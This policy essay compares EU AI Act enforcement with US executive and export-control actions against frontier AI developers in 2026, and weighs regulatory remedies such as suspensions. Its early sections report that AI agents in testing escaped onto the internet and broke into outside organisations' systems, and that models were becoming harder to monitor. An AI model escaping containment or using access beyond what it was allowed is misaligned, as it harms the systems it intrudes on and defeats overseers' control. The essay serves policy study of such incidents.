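The Commission continued to apply informal pressure after it gained formal powers. At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission could issue this warning easily and without evidence, but the warning did not commit it to act. Companies will take such warnings less seriously if the Commission never follows one with a formal step.

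During the summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not escape.

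By late November, the Commission's questions had become more specific. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary, and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about themselves. The second demand may matter more in the short run, because without that capacity the Commission may not be able to tell when a company's reply is false.

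*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Four months after its powers began, the AI Office had therefore announced no order or fine against either company.

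### Whether the Act reaches accidents during testing

The outcome of the proceedings would depend partly on whether the Act covers the incidents. The lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that the incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the company's failure to foresee and prevent the escape.

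The Commission would also have to prove intention or negligence. Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, notes that under the EU's product liability rules a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. Under Article 101, a lack of intention would not protect a negligent company. The Commission would need records showing, for instance, who had checked that the test network was closed and whether anyone had raised a concern.

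The companies could also argue that a fine would be retroactive. Both had disclosed incidents by the end of July, when the underlying duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. This objection would not apply to a misleading reply to a request sent in August or later, or to a weakness in risk assessment that continued after 2 August.

A missing report may be the easiest failure to prove, because anyone can check whether a report arrived, while judging whether a risk assessment was good enough takes expertise and invites disagreement. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required on an earlier incident, in May. OpenAI could still argue that the Act did not cover the incident.

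Members of an access programme use the model for real work, so the AI Office might find it easier to bring a case about bad vetting than about a model that escaped from a laboratory. But if the companies win the argument over testing, a developer would have more reason to describe the first months of its next programme as a test.

Choosing a remedy is also difficult. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing a restriction can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Pandit would focus instead on preventing the next incident, perhaps by restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. Replacing the model can make a recall pointless, but the company can still be fined for the earlier breach. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts that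 period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

### The American export order and the framework nobody has seen

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing frontier models, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, but Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. It needed the department's permission to restore them on 1 July.

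OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. A company can in principle refuse such a request, but it would have to consider what officials might do next. The executive order's voluntary testing framework was supposed to make such dealings more regular. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News, and Conner found that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

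Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, arguing that a licence is any permission a company needs to supply its product, whatever officials call it. Anthropic could not restore its models until the Commerce Department agreed, and OpenAI changed a release because officials asked. Under the executive order, the government can also examine a model before the company's partners receive it and help choose those partners. A developer planning a release therefore has good reason to ask officials first, as it would if a statute required a licence.

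The government says that the framework is voluntary and that the executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing. No general law requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a model, and OpenAI formally made its own decision. The government can also fairly say that the June order relied on separate export powers, used against one company.

The government is describing the law and Conner is describing how it works in practice, so their positions are less opposed than they appear. Conner's description seems right for the models withdrawn in June, but the evidence is weaker for models in general. One order and one limited release don't show that every developer needs approval, and a company may agree to a delay because it shares the government's concern. A better test would be a case in which a developer declined to submit a powerful model, released it anyway and suffered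 no retaliation. Outsiders can't identify such a case while the framework stays secret, because they don't know which models it covers.

Unlike a proper licensing statute, the American arrangement has no published rules and no clear route of appeal. Four days before the export order, J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the executive order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The events of June support his criticism, although the Commerce Department acted under other powers.

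### Comparing the two systems

The EU's procedure protects companies more, while the American approach lets officials act faster. Part of that protection comes from Article 94 of the EU AI Act, which extends the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules to model developers.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A published statute and procedural rules | Export-control law for the June order; an executive order for voluntary testing |
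| Speed | Requests within 22 days of the powers starting; no formal proceedings after four months | Two models withdrawn ten days after the executive order; restored 19 days later |
| Openness | The rules are public, but the Commission has not published its requests or the replies | The framework is unpublished and the threshold for covered models is classified |
| Appeal | A hearing before any fine, then the Court of Justice | The executive order creates no enforceable rights; no published route under the framework |
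| Other countries' access | A restriction applies to the EU market | The June order cut off users worldwide; the framework's effect on foreign governments is unknown |

The EU is less open in practice than its published rules suggest. Virkkunen declined to name the recipients of the first requests, and the public learned about the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic largely from journalists. Some secrecy is reasonable because companies' replies may describe weaknesses attackers could use. But the Commission could publish its standard questions and the number of requests without revealing anything dangerous.

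The effects abroad are also uneven. If the Commission restricted a model in Europe, an American hospital could keep using it. When the US government ordered a stop to Mythos 5, European defenders lost it too, and the order was one reason ENISA waited so long for access. However well the AI Act is drafted, the EU therefore depends on American decisions in a way that the United States does not depend on European ones.

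The European system can act too late. Someone who stole a member's account might need only an afternoon to copy working exploits. The AI Office would need an answer from the company to learn what happened, and might need an evaluation before it could order a remedy. It can take interim measures in such emergencies, but only if there is at least an apparent breach of the Act. If the model is still in a limited preview, the company can dispute that the Act applies at all, and this legal doubt would delay interim measures in the early months of a programme.

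Delay also has a less visible effect on other developers, who watch the first cases to learn what the law requires. While the dispute over testing continues, a cautious company may spend money on precautions that its competitors avoid. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the powers it needed but lacked the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately. The complaint is plausible because the Office's evaluation unit is small, but more staff would not settle what the Act covers.

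The American system can fail when officials act quickly for a bad reason that nobody can examine. The June order may have prevented a serious attack, or it may have taken useful models from thousands of customers for very little benefit. Without a formal test or an agreed threshold, outsiders can't tell which. Other developers can't learn how to avoid the same treatment, and officials who made a mistake would be likely to repeat it. The lack of stated reasons would also make it easy to hide that an order was meant to punish a company that had quarrelled with the administration.

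A government could act almost as quickly, with much less secrecy, by using short emergency suspensions that end automatically. Officials might, for example, be able to suspend a model for seven days but then have to give the company written reasons and persuade a judge to extend the order. Any part of the reasons that described an attack method could be kept secret. A mistaken order could still last a week, but a suspension could not continue merely because nobody was able to challenge it.

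### What to do after a bad finding

Not every fault in an access programme justifies a public fight. A regulator could choose among the following responses, roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | The company admits the fault and can fix it within days | Outsiders can't tell whether it did |
| Binding commitments | A vetting or monitoring process needs rebuilding | The company can bargain for easy terms |
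| Limits on one member or tier | The danger comes from a known account or group | Other members may have the same weakness |
| Public finding or fine | The company was careless or gave misleading answers | It may come long after the harm |
| Suspension of the programme | The danger is serious and nobody can isolate it | Honest defenders lose the model too |

A private warning is often the fastest way to close a security hole, and publicity before the repair could help attackers. The regulator should still record the warning, set a deadline and check the fix. Without a record, a new official can't tell whether a company has made mistakes before, and the company can later claim that nobody objected. If the fault put members' systems at risk, they need to know about it, even if the public has to wait.

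Suspension is harder to judge because it mostly cuts off defenders. A criminal may have another model or have already copied an exploit, while a hospital's security contractor could lose its best tool halfway through a repair. Mosk's main estimate is equivalent to about 470 extra published flaws a month across 13 firms. If those firms lost the model for 19 days and the extra disclosures stopped, they would publish roughly 300 fewer flaws in that time. The June order may not have had this effect, since the firms might have kept using the older Mythos Preview. They could also find many of the flaws later, and the figure does not count repairs that other tools would make possible.

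A regulator could weigh the two kinds of harm as in this invented example. Suppose a fault in monitoring creates a 0.1% chance each day of an attack costing $10 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a day, while the programme prevents $4 million of other damage a day. Suspending the whole programme would bring a net benefit of $6 million a day. Closing only the top tier might remove 80% of the expected loss and give up a quarter of the defensive benefit, for a net benefit of $8 million − $1 million = $7 million a day, so the narrower measure is better. Full suspension would be better if the expected loss from the fault were above $15 million a day, because the 20% that remained after closing only the top tier would exceed the $3 million of defensive benefit preserved.

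No regulator will know these numbers precisely, and a company has an interest in exaggerating the defensive benefit. But the regulator can ask for some of this information before a crisis, including how many members are responding to live attacks on a typical day, which members could switch to another model, and how quickly the company can close one tier without affecting the rest. The ability to suspend a single tier should be a condition the company meets in advance, because otherwise the regulator can only choose between stopping the whole programme and leaving it all running.

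If suspension is necessary, some precautions would reduce the harm to defenders. Members should keep the reports and patches the model has already produced, because losing them would delay repairs without making an attack harder. The company could let a few supervised staff finish urgent work for members under attack. The regulator should say what the company has to fix before access returns, since members can't plan around a suspension of unknown length.

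A suspension would also cut off public bodies that use the model, which gives them a reason to oppose it even when it is justified. Their evidence about the harm it would cause is worth hearing, but they shouldn't make the decision.
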